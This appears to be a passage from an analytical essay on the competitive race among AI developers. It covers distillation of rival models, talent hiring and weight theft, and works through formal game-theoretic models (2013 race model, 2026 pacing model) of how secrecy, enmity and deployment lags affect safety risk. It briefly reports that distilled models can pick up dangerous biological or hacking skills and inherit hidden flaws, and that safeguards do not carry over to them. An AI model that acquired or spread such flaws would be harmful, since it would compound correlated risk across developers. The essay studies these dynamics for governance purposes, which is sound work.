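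Epoch AI tentatively estimates that, across a broad range of tasks, distillation lets a developer match a model using several times less computation, though probably not ten times less. For a narrow skill, the saving can be far larger. Only about 4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, are enough to distill R1. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At that length, MiniMax and Moonshot collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, enough to meaningfully improve a model's later training. Lambert judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, but if its exchanges in July were equally long, it collected 120 to 300 billion tokens in two weeks.

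Reinforcement learning makes copied outputs less useful. A model trained this way learns from its own attempts, so a rival's transcripts can give it a better starting point but can't replace the practice, and generating the attempts uses most of the computing power. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, argues that copying therefore matters less as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. He also doubts the agencies' claim that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, because Fable 5 came out too late. In its September report, Anthropic likewise says the campaigns it attributed targeted Opus, an older line of models.

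Changes in the American lead over China also fit poorly with the idea that distillation is the core of Chinese progress. On Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, the lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026). The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", so most of the narrowing came before the copying they describe, and the gap widened during it. Earlier campaigns may have escaped notice, and the gap might have grown more without copying. Still, *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) is probably right that Chinese developers would keep advancing without distillation. Chips may be the tighter limit. Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases and expects to take twelve or more if it loses all its overseas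 computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Copying also affects safety. Anthropic says that its safeguards against misusing Claude don't carry over to a distilled model. In its own experiments, distilled models gained dangerous biological or hacking skills even from transcripts that had little to do with either. Hidden flaws can carry over too, though *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) found that they did so unevenly in experiments on two model families. If several developers distill the same model, their models may inherit the same flaw, which makes it more likely that several runs will go wrong together.

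### Skilled staff and stolen weights

Much of what researchers know never gets written down, such as which failed experiment was nearly right or when a run that looks broken will recover, and a rival can get this knowledge only by hiring the researchers. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. That summer it recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT, and Trapit Bansal, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

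A bonus that large is easier to understand given the cost of experiments. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, so a recruit who could cut a budget of that size by 2% would save $100 million and be worth the bonus. Meta already had plenty of chips but was shorter of knowledge about how to use them. Its offers show only what it hoped to gain, and in April 2026 Epoch AI still considered the results of the hiring an open question. *Wired* reported that at least two recruits had gone back to OpenAI within weeks.

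Hiring tends to help developers that are already rich. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who join American institutions stay there.

A thief who gets the weights saves the most, because the weights are the product of the entire run and all the experiments behind it. A trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, fills one terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in a little over two hours. The thief still needs chips to run the model and doesn't learn how to build its successor. But the thief does get the model's full output probabilities, and can use them to distill the model in the original, more informative way.

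In the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security. They judged that no developer could yet reach the top level, which would stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. There is little public evidence of actual theft. The best-known leak was of Meta's LLaMA in 2023. Meta had shared the model with approved researchers, and one of them apparently passed it on. Weight theft matters only for closed models, because developers of open-weight models publish the weights.

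### How leakage both strengthens and weakens the race

Leakage pushes developers to hurry. It shortens a leader's advantage, so a leader that pauses for safety work gets overtaken sooner. It also keeps more developers in the race, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

But leakage also makes a lead less valuable. If rivals can copy the winner within months, the payoff for racing alone might fall from 5 to 3, which turns the prisoner's dilemma described earlier into a stag hunt. Copying also helps a developer that holds back while its rival races. If this raises its payoff from 0 to 1, holding back becomes the better choice when the chance that the rival also holds back is above 1/2, instead of 2/3. These payoffs leave out the harm that may follow when more developers have dangerous models.

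*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) applies the same reasoning to governments. It argues that because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, a country that gives up safety rules for speed makes a lasting sacrifice for a lead of a few months. The argument holds as long as such a short lead isn't decisive. But if the leader's models can speed up its own research, the lead may grow before rivals can copy them. A leader can also keep its best models to itself, which helps protect them from copying but lengthens the deployment lag. Anthropic, for example, saw no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which the general public can't use.

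Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports that one sponsor of the bill complained that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" and that copying rewards theft over innovation. There is little sign so far that copying has weakened the incentive to lead, a change that someone who wants a slower race might welcome. OpenAI roughly tripled its computing budget in 2026, the year the reported copying reached its greatest scale.

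### Openness and the case against secrecy

Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) is still the standard analysis of whether secrecy is safer than openness. It separates openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Bostrom expects more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, since more people can use and improve what exists. He worries about the period just before very advanced AI arrives. A leader with a year's advantage can spend up to a year on safety and still finish first, but openness about code and science shrinks that lead. In a close enough race, any developer that adopts a safety method that takes extra time or reduces performance loses to one that doesn't.

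Bostrom also sees benefits in openness. It makes a single company or state less likely to gain control over everyone else, and it lets outsiders do safety research on the most advanced systems. He concludes that openness about safety techniques and goals is plausibly good in every respect, while openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could make the final stage more dangerous. A formal race model from 2013 has a related result about knowing rivals' progress.

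The argument for secrecy works only if the leader would use its lead to work on safety. Using the extra months to get further ahead would leave the world no safer, and we can't tell from Bostrom's analysis which the leader would do. It is also hard to share safety work without sharing capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human preferences began largely as a way to make AI systems do what people want, and it then helped turn language models into commercial products.

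Secrecy can do harm even when the leader means well. A warning from one developer's run helps the others only if they hear about it. Defenses against distillation also make independent checks harder. Anthropic has tightened its vetting of educational accounts and security research programs because copiers exploited them, and Claude now gives summaries of its reasoning. The three agencies advise companies to "subtly alter" responses to suspected copiers. If a company did this to an outside researcher by mistake, the researcher would unknowingly be testing a deliberately worse model.

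Developers can share sensitive information when they see a common interest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set up a joint mechanism against distillation in spring 2026, according to Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). They could use a similar channel for safety warnings, although they would be less comfortable admitting flaws in their own models than reporting distillation by others.

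Secrecy also makes promises harder to check. Suppose a developer says it has paused a run, and a rival that could see its work would be 75% confident that this was true. In the original stag hunt, that is enough for the rival to hold back too. If the developer hides its work and the rival's confidence falls to 60%, racing becomes the rival's better choice, even if the developer has kept its word.

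## The 2013 race model: how rivalry and information reduce caution

Secrecy affects how much risk AI developers take, as well as whether they believe each other's promises. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first formal model of a race in which developers cut corners on safety to finish first. Its most surprising conclusion was that developers take more risk when they know more about each other's progress. This is only partly right, and the mathematics is simple enough to show when the conclusion fails.

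### The rules of the race

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

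A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team loses when a rival wins safely. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team can have some enmity without hating its rivals. For example, a developer that values its own success at 100, a rival's success at 50 and a disaster at −400 has an enmity of (100 − 50)/(100 + 400), or 0.1.

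The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ = 1, the weakest possible team can tie with the strongest by taking no precautions while the strongest takes them all. If μ = 2, the strongest team can take every precaution and still win easily.

### When every team can see the gap

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of almost *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Undercutting is therefore worthwhile when

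*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses the most safety it can have without losing, which is *s* = min(1, Δ/*e*). When the gap Δ is 0.3 and the enmity *e* is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 0.7. If the enmity is 0.5 instead, it chooses 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 0.4.

The follower loses in both cases, but its readiness to cut corners makes the race dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), which later extended the model, gives the follower's safety as (1 − *e*) × min(1, Δ/*e*), or 0.3 in the example with an enmity of 0.5. The two scores are then equal, so the leader would lose if it took any more care.

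To get the average risk, we weight each gap by how often it occurs. For two teams, the probability density of a gap Δ is 2(μ − Δ)/μ², so small gaps are the most common. With *e* = 1 and μ = 1, the average chance of disaster is

∫₀¹ (1 − Δ) × 2(1 − Δ) dΔ = 2/3.

With μ = 2, gaps above 1 carry no risk, and the average is

∫₀¹ (1 − Δ) × (2 − Δ)/2 dΔ = 5/12.

Risk here depends only on the ratio of μ to *e*, so halving enmity reduces it as much as doubling μ. Armstrong and colleagues thought that technology largely determines μ, though funders could favor lines of research in which teams gain little from recklessness. They saw more hope in reducing enmity through trust, shared discoveries and joint projects.

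### What happens when capabilities are hidden

The paper also covers two cases with less information. In one, teams know nobody's capability, including their own. All of them then choose the same safety level, *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the expected loss from this added risk balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that number is above 1, teams choose complete safety.

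In the other case, each team knows only its own capability *x*. It chooses a safety level *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), again up to a maximum of 1. Stronger teams are more careful because they can give up more speed and still have a chance of winning.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity and μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
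|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| *e* = 0.1, μ = 1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |

In the model, complete ignorance is always the safest state. Armstrong and colleagues argued that AI researchers in 2013 were close to it, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which route would work. Developers now run trial models before each large run and compare their results on public benchmarks, so that description is no longer realistic. The choice today is between private and public knowledge. The paper's abstract claims that more information means more danger, but the paper's formulas don't fully support that claim for this choice. The body of the paper acknowledges an exception when μ and enmity are both low.

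Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when capability matters a lot. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, so the winner is reckless only when every team is weak. The chance of that falls as 1/μⁿ. If capabilities are public, even two very strong teams will take risks when they are close, and the chance of a close race falls only as 1/μ.

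When enmity is low, secrecy can be much more dangerous than public knowledge of capabilities. A follower that can see it is behind will usually give up, since it hardly minds losing. But a leader that can't see its rivals has to allow for a weaker team that is skimping on safety, so it skimps somewhat too. In the last row of the table, making capabilities public reduces the risk from 39% to 10%. At an enmity of 0.5, public knowledge is safer until μ reaches about 1.7. This matters because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, racing itself is likely to promote secrecy.

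### More teams

With public information, more teams always mean more risk, because the top two are likely to be closer together. The average gap between them is μ/(*n* + 1). At *e* = 1 and μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. With no information, the same increase in teams raises it from 50% to 80%, because each team is less likely to win and so has less reason to make its own AI safe.

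When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make the race safer. At an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk of disaster is higher with five teams (72%) than with two (56%). At μ = 5, it is lower with five teams (1.3%) than with two (3%). With more teams, it is less likely that all of them are weak, and when μ is high this outweighs the added pressure. The switch comes at a μ of about 3.8, where capability matters far more than cutting corners. Developers whose models follow each other within weeks or months are probably not in that situation.

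Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more firms mean more risk, using a model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical number of firms, reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for each of them, but they still have a reason to keep racing. Dziuda explains in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that drops out would suffer from a rival's disaster anyway, so it may as well try to win. In the 2013 model, no team can leave the race, and some team always builds the AI.

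### One winner and one choice

The 2013 model gives the whole prize to whoever finishes first, but in practice a lead may be worth less. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the benefits of winning may be overestimated, and the leaks between developers described earlier make a lead harder to keep. In the model, a smaller prize means lower enmity, so this objection changes the model's inputs more than its mechanism.

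A race can still be very fast when finishing first doesn't guarantee the prize. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which arriving early only improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize. A year's head start multiplies those odds by 2.5, so a lab one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing labs get through it in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If arriving early didn't improve their odds, they would take 55 months and the risk would be 12%. The 18 months and 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the 2.5 to fit them. The comparison therefore shows that better odds of winning can be enough to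 drive a dangerous race, but not that they are driving one among real labs.

The assumption that each team chooses its level of safety only once is harder to defend. A real developer can take risks early, when its models can do little harm, and become more careful as the models improve. It can also slow down in response to a rival doing so. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) class the 2013 model as static for this reason, and their own model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets firms adjust their speed at any time.

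The model also assumes that each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit. But some safety work improves the product, as reinforcement learning from human preferences did, and teams don't need an agreement with their rivals to do it. The model applies only to precautions that slow a developer down, such as long testing or delaying a run.

The model also can't represent a developer that considers a rival's success worse than a disaster, because enmity can't exceed 1. A developer that thinks a disaster would be vastly worse than losing has an enmity close to 0. In the model, such developers take large risks only if they are almost level or can't see each other's capability. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that states may find it in their own interest to pause if they fear disaster enough.

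### When several runs finish together

In the 2013 model, only the winner can cause a disaster. This assumption makes sense if the first powerful AI ends the competition, but much less sense if several developers finish large training runs within the same few months and all deploy their models.

In the earlier example, with a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the follower's is 0.3. The follower's lower safety doesn't affect the risk of disaster, because its AI never runs, so the risk is 40%. If both systems ran and their accidents were independent, the chance of avoiding disaster would be 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18, and the risk would rise to 82%.

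That calculation holds the teams' choices fixed, but they would probably change, because a developer whose system will run even if it comes second has more reason to make it safe. The simplest case is two teams that know neither team's capability. In the original model, each chooses *s* = μ/(2*e*). If both systems run, one team's payoff is *s*₁*s*₂ × (1 − *e* + *eP*), where *P* is its chance of coming first. The earlier reasoning about a tiny cut in safety then gives *s* = μ(2 − *e*)/(2*e*), again up to a maximum of 1. This level is never lower than the original one, and the increase is greatest when enmity is low.

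The result depends heavily on enmity. At *e* = 1 and μ = 1, both teams keep their safety at 0.5, because a team that comes second gets nothing whether or not its system is safe. With two systems running instead of one, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. At *e* = 0.5 and μ = 0.6, the teams raise their safety from 0.6 to 0.9, and the risk falls from 40% to 19% despite the second system. Simultaneous runs are thus most dangerous between developers that place the least value on coming second. Shared flaws would change these figures, since accidents would no longer be independent.

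Emery-Xu and colleagues found a more pessimistic result when they assumed that the winner accounts for a fraction γ of overall safety and the loser for the rest, so that safety is γ*s*₁ + (1 − γ)*s*₂ if the first team wins. In their results, a larger share for the loser always made the race more dangerous. In the no-information case with *e* = 1, μ = 1 and the highest score certain to win, an equal split cuts each team's safety from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the risk from 50% to 75%. Each team takes fewer precautions because it gets only part of their benefit.

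The two calculations differ because Emery-Xu and colleagues divide a fixed amount of danger between the teams, whereas a second powerful AI adds its own danger. Their version suits a technology that several states test while working toward a single final product. The multiplication seems closer to the case of separate models in use at the same time.

### When sharing information helps

Emery-Xu and colleagues also add luck. Instead of always giving victory to the highest score, they let the first team win with probability

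*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)),

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two scores and *e*, in this formula only, is the mathematical constant 2.718. The number *m* is called decisiveness. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as *m* grows without limit the 2013 rule returns. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time and a lead of 0.3 wins 86%.

With an enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains little, and two teams that can see they are close both become much more careful. Teams with private information adjust more slowly. Even above 6, openness may do little harm at these settings. As *m* grows without limit, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49.5% with either kind of information, so the difference disappears again.

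It is hard to know where AI development falls on this scale. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology builds on an existing one and researchers know what their efforts will achieve. Scaling up a known training method fits that description fairly well, but searching for a new method fits it much less well.

Their historical examples show how the same rivals can react differently to public and private information. In 1957 the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, and the United States, which was close behind, hurriedly launched its own satellite four months later. In the missile race, the Soviet Union boasted but didn't prove its claims. The US Air Force privately believed the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Reliable information might have prevented that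 buildup. But the authors chose these cases to illustrate the model, and the number of missiles a country builds is weak evidence of how carefully it builds them.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, replaces the single choice with a race over time. In each period, two states can deploy a technology, wait until they understand it better, or deploy a weaker version they already understand well. In the 2013 model with public information, a bigger gap is always safer. In the newer model, a laggard that hates losing and has a reasonable chance of winning with crude technology will gamble before the leader gets further ahead. If it catches up, it can be more careful, so a tie is safer than a gap. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is too weak to win, it holds back, and a gap is safer than a tie.

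Helping a laggard catch up can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous. Leaked knowledge might lead an already capable rival to take fewer desperate risks, but it might also make a serious competitor of a rival that had no chance of winning.

Even sharing safety research can increase the overall risk of disaster. In one of the draft's examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Between 17% and 20% the laggard waits, and above 20% the leader waits too. If research reduced the chance from 21% to 16%, both would deploy, and the overall risk would rise. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back small improvements until they add up to a large one. The problem is smaller when enmity is high, because states that already deploy their most dangerous version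 can only benefit from making it safer. These results describe the safest equilibrium in each case, so real rivals could face a higher risk.

A leader can also share technology in exchange for restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a bargain like the one in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which a laggard gives up the most dangerous research and receives other discoveries from the leader. Money doesn't work as well, because a leader that gets far enough ahead has no reason to keep paying. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the agreement. When the rewards of winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

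Gan considers the extreme case in which every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's work raises the risk from the frontier they all share. Labs therefore slow to the pace that is best for them as a group, which in Gan's scenario means 69 months and a 6% chance of catastrophe. In the 2013 model, by contrast, equal capabilities mean a gap of zero, and with any enmity at all the leader's safety is then zero too. The results differ because a lab in the 2013 model can still gain a private advantage by cutting safety after it has shared everything, while in Gan's model its rivals immediately get any progress it makes. Real publication falls between the two, because labs publish late and keep some of their work to themselves.

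## The 2026 pacing model: when self-interested firms slow down without being forced

In September 2026, the month several AI executives called for slower development, Fudenberg and Koh published a model of whether profit alone could lead two firms to slow down. Unlike the static 2013 model, it can represent a firm that slows down because its rival has done so, or speeds up because its rival has cheated. In the model, both firms can slow down without being forced if the danger is great enough. At moderate levels of danger, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

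### How the model works

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of institutions' preparedness, rises at a constant rate *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When it is above, both firms face the same hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. The hazard may be constant or grow with the distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't remove the risk immediately, because the risk lasts until the threshold reaches the more capable firm's level.

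A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Firms discount future profits at rate *r*. The examples below use α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 3, as do some of the paper's examples. At these values, gaining one unit of capability multiplies a firm's profit by 7.4 and cuts its rival's by 63%. The model's time unit doesn't correspond to any calendar period. If it were a year, a dollar of profit a year away would be worth only five cents today.

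Pacing in this model means staying exactly on the threshold by developing at speed *g*, which carries no risk at all.

### Three levels of danger

Suppose the two firms both start at the threshold and the hazard above it is a constant λ. If both race instead of pacing, each develops faster by 1 − *g* and its profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), but they face a hazard of λ. Joint pacing is therefore worth more to both firms when λ is above (1 − *g*)(α − β).

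Now suppose one firm is ahead and its rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to speed *g*, its profit growth falls by (1 − *g*)α because the rival doesn't slow down too. Slowing down alone is worthwhile only if λ exceeds this higher number. These are the two cutoffs in the paper's main theorem. When the hazard grows with distance, the theorem uses an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make endless racing from the threshold worth the same amount.

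| Effective hazard | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium keeps both firms pacing forever |
| From (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not |

The equilibria in the theorem are stricter than an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Each firm's speed depends only on the two capabilities and the safety threshold. Neither firm can gain by changing its plan from any starting position, even one the firms would never reach.

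When the danger is low, pacing fails because either firm can break away and earn at least as much as if both had raced, since the other firm can't go faster than full speed. At a hazard of 0.4, joint racing is worth 1/(*r* − α + β + λ), or 0.417, and joint pacing is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)), or 0.400, both as multiples of one time unit's profit at the starting rate. Both firms prefer the race, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. But the race carries a 33% chance of disaster in each time unit, and the model leaves out the harm to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that took those losses into account would pace more readily.

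In the middle range, the firms face something like the stag hunt described earlier. Both would rather pace together, but each should race if the other races. At a hazard of 0.9, joint racing is worth 0.345 to each firm, and joint pacing is still worth 0.400.

### Why slowing down alone may achieve nothing

In one of the paper's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader is exactly on the threshold, 0.1 units of capability ahead of its rival. The leader slows to speed 0.5 while the rival races, so the rival catches up after 0.2 time units. If both firms then pace, slowing down is worth 0.3699 to the leader, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the beginning. If the rival keeps racing and the leader has to start racing again, slowing down is worth only 0.3396, because the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety.

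The difference between 0.3396 and 0.3448 is small, so a 17% chance that the rival will pace after catching up is enough to make the slowdown worthwhile for the leader. A larger lead requires more trust, because the leader has more to give up. With a lead of 0.2, the chance has to be 48%. If the hazard is constant, a leader more than 0.29 ahead keeps racing even when it is certain the rival will pace. At a hazard of 0.6, that limit is only 0.04.

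Firms can also start pacing too late. If they are level with each other but already above the threshold, pacing requires them to pause until safety catches up, and during the pause they face the hazard while their profits don't grow. With a constant hazard of 0.9, they will wait at most 0.12 time units, and if safety needs longer, they do better to race forever. The middle range therefore supports pacing only between firms that are fairly close to each other and to the threshold.

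UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, in which rivals also slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. That result depends on a credible commitment, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, no firm can bind itself, and every firm can start racing again at any time.

### The threat of renewed racing

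The threat of a return to racing can also sustain pacing. Suppose both firms promise to pace until either one stops, and then to race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat works if joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing and the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)α. The limit on the hazard keeps the threat believable, because a firm facing greater danger might not want to carry it out, though it would also have less need for a threat.

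This result holds for many kinds of profit, but only if pacing is at least as valuable as racing at every capability level the firms will reach. Permanent pacing therefore fails if the firms can foresee a level at which racing will be more valuable. That could happen if, for example, a model that can automate AI research were worth far more than earlier models.

Firms that can see each other's progress can also keep pacing without the threat. In the theorem's pacing equilibrium, nobody punishes a firm that gets ahead. The follower races until it catches up, and the leader waits whenever waiting is in its own interest. Real companies might find this easier to keep to than a promise to race forever after a single breach.

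High danger rules out endless racing even if firms can base their plans on everything that has happened so far. A firm can pause and let its rival take the lead. The rival then wants to avoid a disaster for its own sake, which also protects the firm that paused. For *g* above 1/2 and *r* above α, Fudenberg and Koh use this argument to derive an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any date.

Cooperation doesn't always mean safety. Some very patient firms (*r* + λ below α) have an equilibrium in which they take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would from safe pacing. Low danger also doesn't always leave endless racing as the only alternative. The paper proves that it does only when *r* + λ is also above (α² + β²)/(α − β). In the example, that threshold is 5 and *r* + λ is at most 3.5, so some partial or temporary restraint may be possible.

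### What hidden models change

So far, the pacing model has assumed that each firm sees the other's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then add a deployment lag of length *L*. A new AI model stays secret for that long, and it earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after its release. A firm can now race in secret for *L*. By the time the rival notices and starts racing, the first firm has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it never loses.

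With a constant hazard, secretly breaking away is worth

*B*(*L*) = (1 − *w*)/(*r* − α + β*g* + λ) + *w*/(*r* − α + β + λ), where *w* = *e*^(−(*r* − α + β*g* + λ)*L*).

*B*(*L*) is a weighted average of two payoffs, one from racing against a rival that never notices and one from racing against a rival that notices at once. As the lag grows, *w* falls and the cheater's payoff moves closer to the higher of the two. Pacing continues as long as *B*(*L*) does not exceed the value of pacing. In the example, we set (1 − *w*)/(1.5 + λ) + *w*/(2 + λ) equal to 0.4 and solve for *L*.

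| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives | Lasting rise in profit from a lead built over that lag |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None | – |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 4% |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 36% |
| 1 or more | Any | – |

If the lag is too long, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. At a hazard of 0.9 and a lag of 1, a firm gets 0.410 by secretly racing while its rival paces, 0.400 if both pace and 0.345 if both race. Both firms still prefer joint pacing to joint racing, but neither can rely on the other to keep pacing.

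The table also shows where transparency about internal models would help. Suppose the lag falls from 0.5 to 0.2. At a hazard of 0.75, this makes pacing possible. At 0.9 the firms could already pace, and at 0.6 the lag is still too long. Transparency alone also can't ensure that firms choose to pace. Joint racing remains a Nash equilibrium at every lag, even when the hazard is above 1, because a firm that is level with a racing rival can't reduce the danger by slowing down. (The paper uses this looser kind of equilibrium when it adds the lag.)

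Real companies do keep models to themselves for some time. In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, Brinton used a chart from the evaluation group METR to compare Anthropic's internal and public models from late February to late September 2026 and found an average gap of about 5 points on a capability index. The lag may get longer. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports concern among staff that some models may be too powerful ever to release.

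The pacing model also leaves out much of what a company gains from a hidden AI model. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's programming product Codex, as saying that GPT-6 Astra "was probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release, and that access to it had moved some plans forward by six months. If secret models speed up a company's own work, the company gains more from cheating than *B*(*L*) suggests, and pacing works only with shorter lags than those in the table. Hidden models can also be dangerous before release, which would make cheating less attractive, but this probably matters less to a company that thinks it has them under control.

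There are at least two ways to shorten the lag. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes that developers not be allowed to use a model to help build its successor until it has been public for 90 days. Rivals could then see each model before its developer used it to pull further ahead, but the rule would also give more powerful models to people who might misuse them. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with employee-like access, could reveal internal progress without a release. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR likewise considers regular company-wide assessments much more promising for misalignment risks than checks on each model at its public release. For pacing, however, the evaluator's findings have to reach the rival. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which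 covers a pilot assessment of this kind, METR calls for clearer standards on what companies must disclose to assessors and to the public.

Faster detection can occasionally make firms less likely to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop only once, permanently, and that suspect their rival may never be willing to stop. If news of a stop travels quickly, a firm loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. When both firms wait, neither stops. In the paper's numerical example, this problem arises only if each firm thinks there is roughly a 7% to 12% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Faster news doesn't cause this problem when firms trust each other more than that, so the result is a weak argument against transparency.

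### Faster safety progress

If safety advances faster, firms can pace at a higher speed and give up less profit by not racing. With a constant hazard, both cutoffs are proportional to 1 − *g*. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces the lower cutoff from 0.5 to 0.2 and the upper cutoff from 1 to 0.4. A hazard of 0.6 therefore moves from the middle range, where firms might race, to the high range, where racing is no longer an equilibrium.

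The effect is weaker if the hazard grows with distance past the threshold, which seems more realistic than a hazard that jumps to its full level as soon as a firm crosses. Faster safety progress then also makes racing less dangerous, because a racing firm moves away from the threshold at a speed of only 1 − *g*. If the hazard is 3 times the distance, one time unit of racing from the threshold brings it to 1.5 when *g* is 0.5 but only to 0.3 when *g* is 0.9. Racing becomes less profitable compared with pacing, but it also takes longer to become dangerous, and the two effects partly cancel out.

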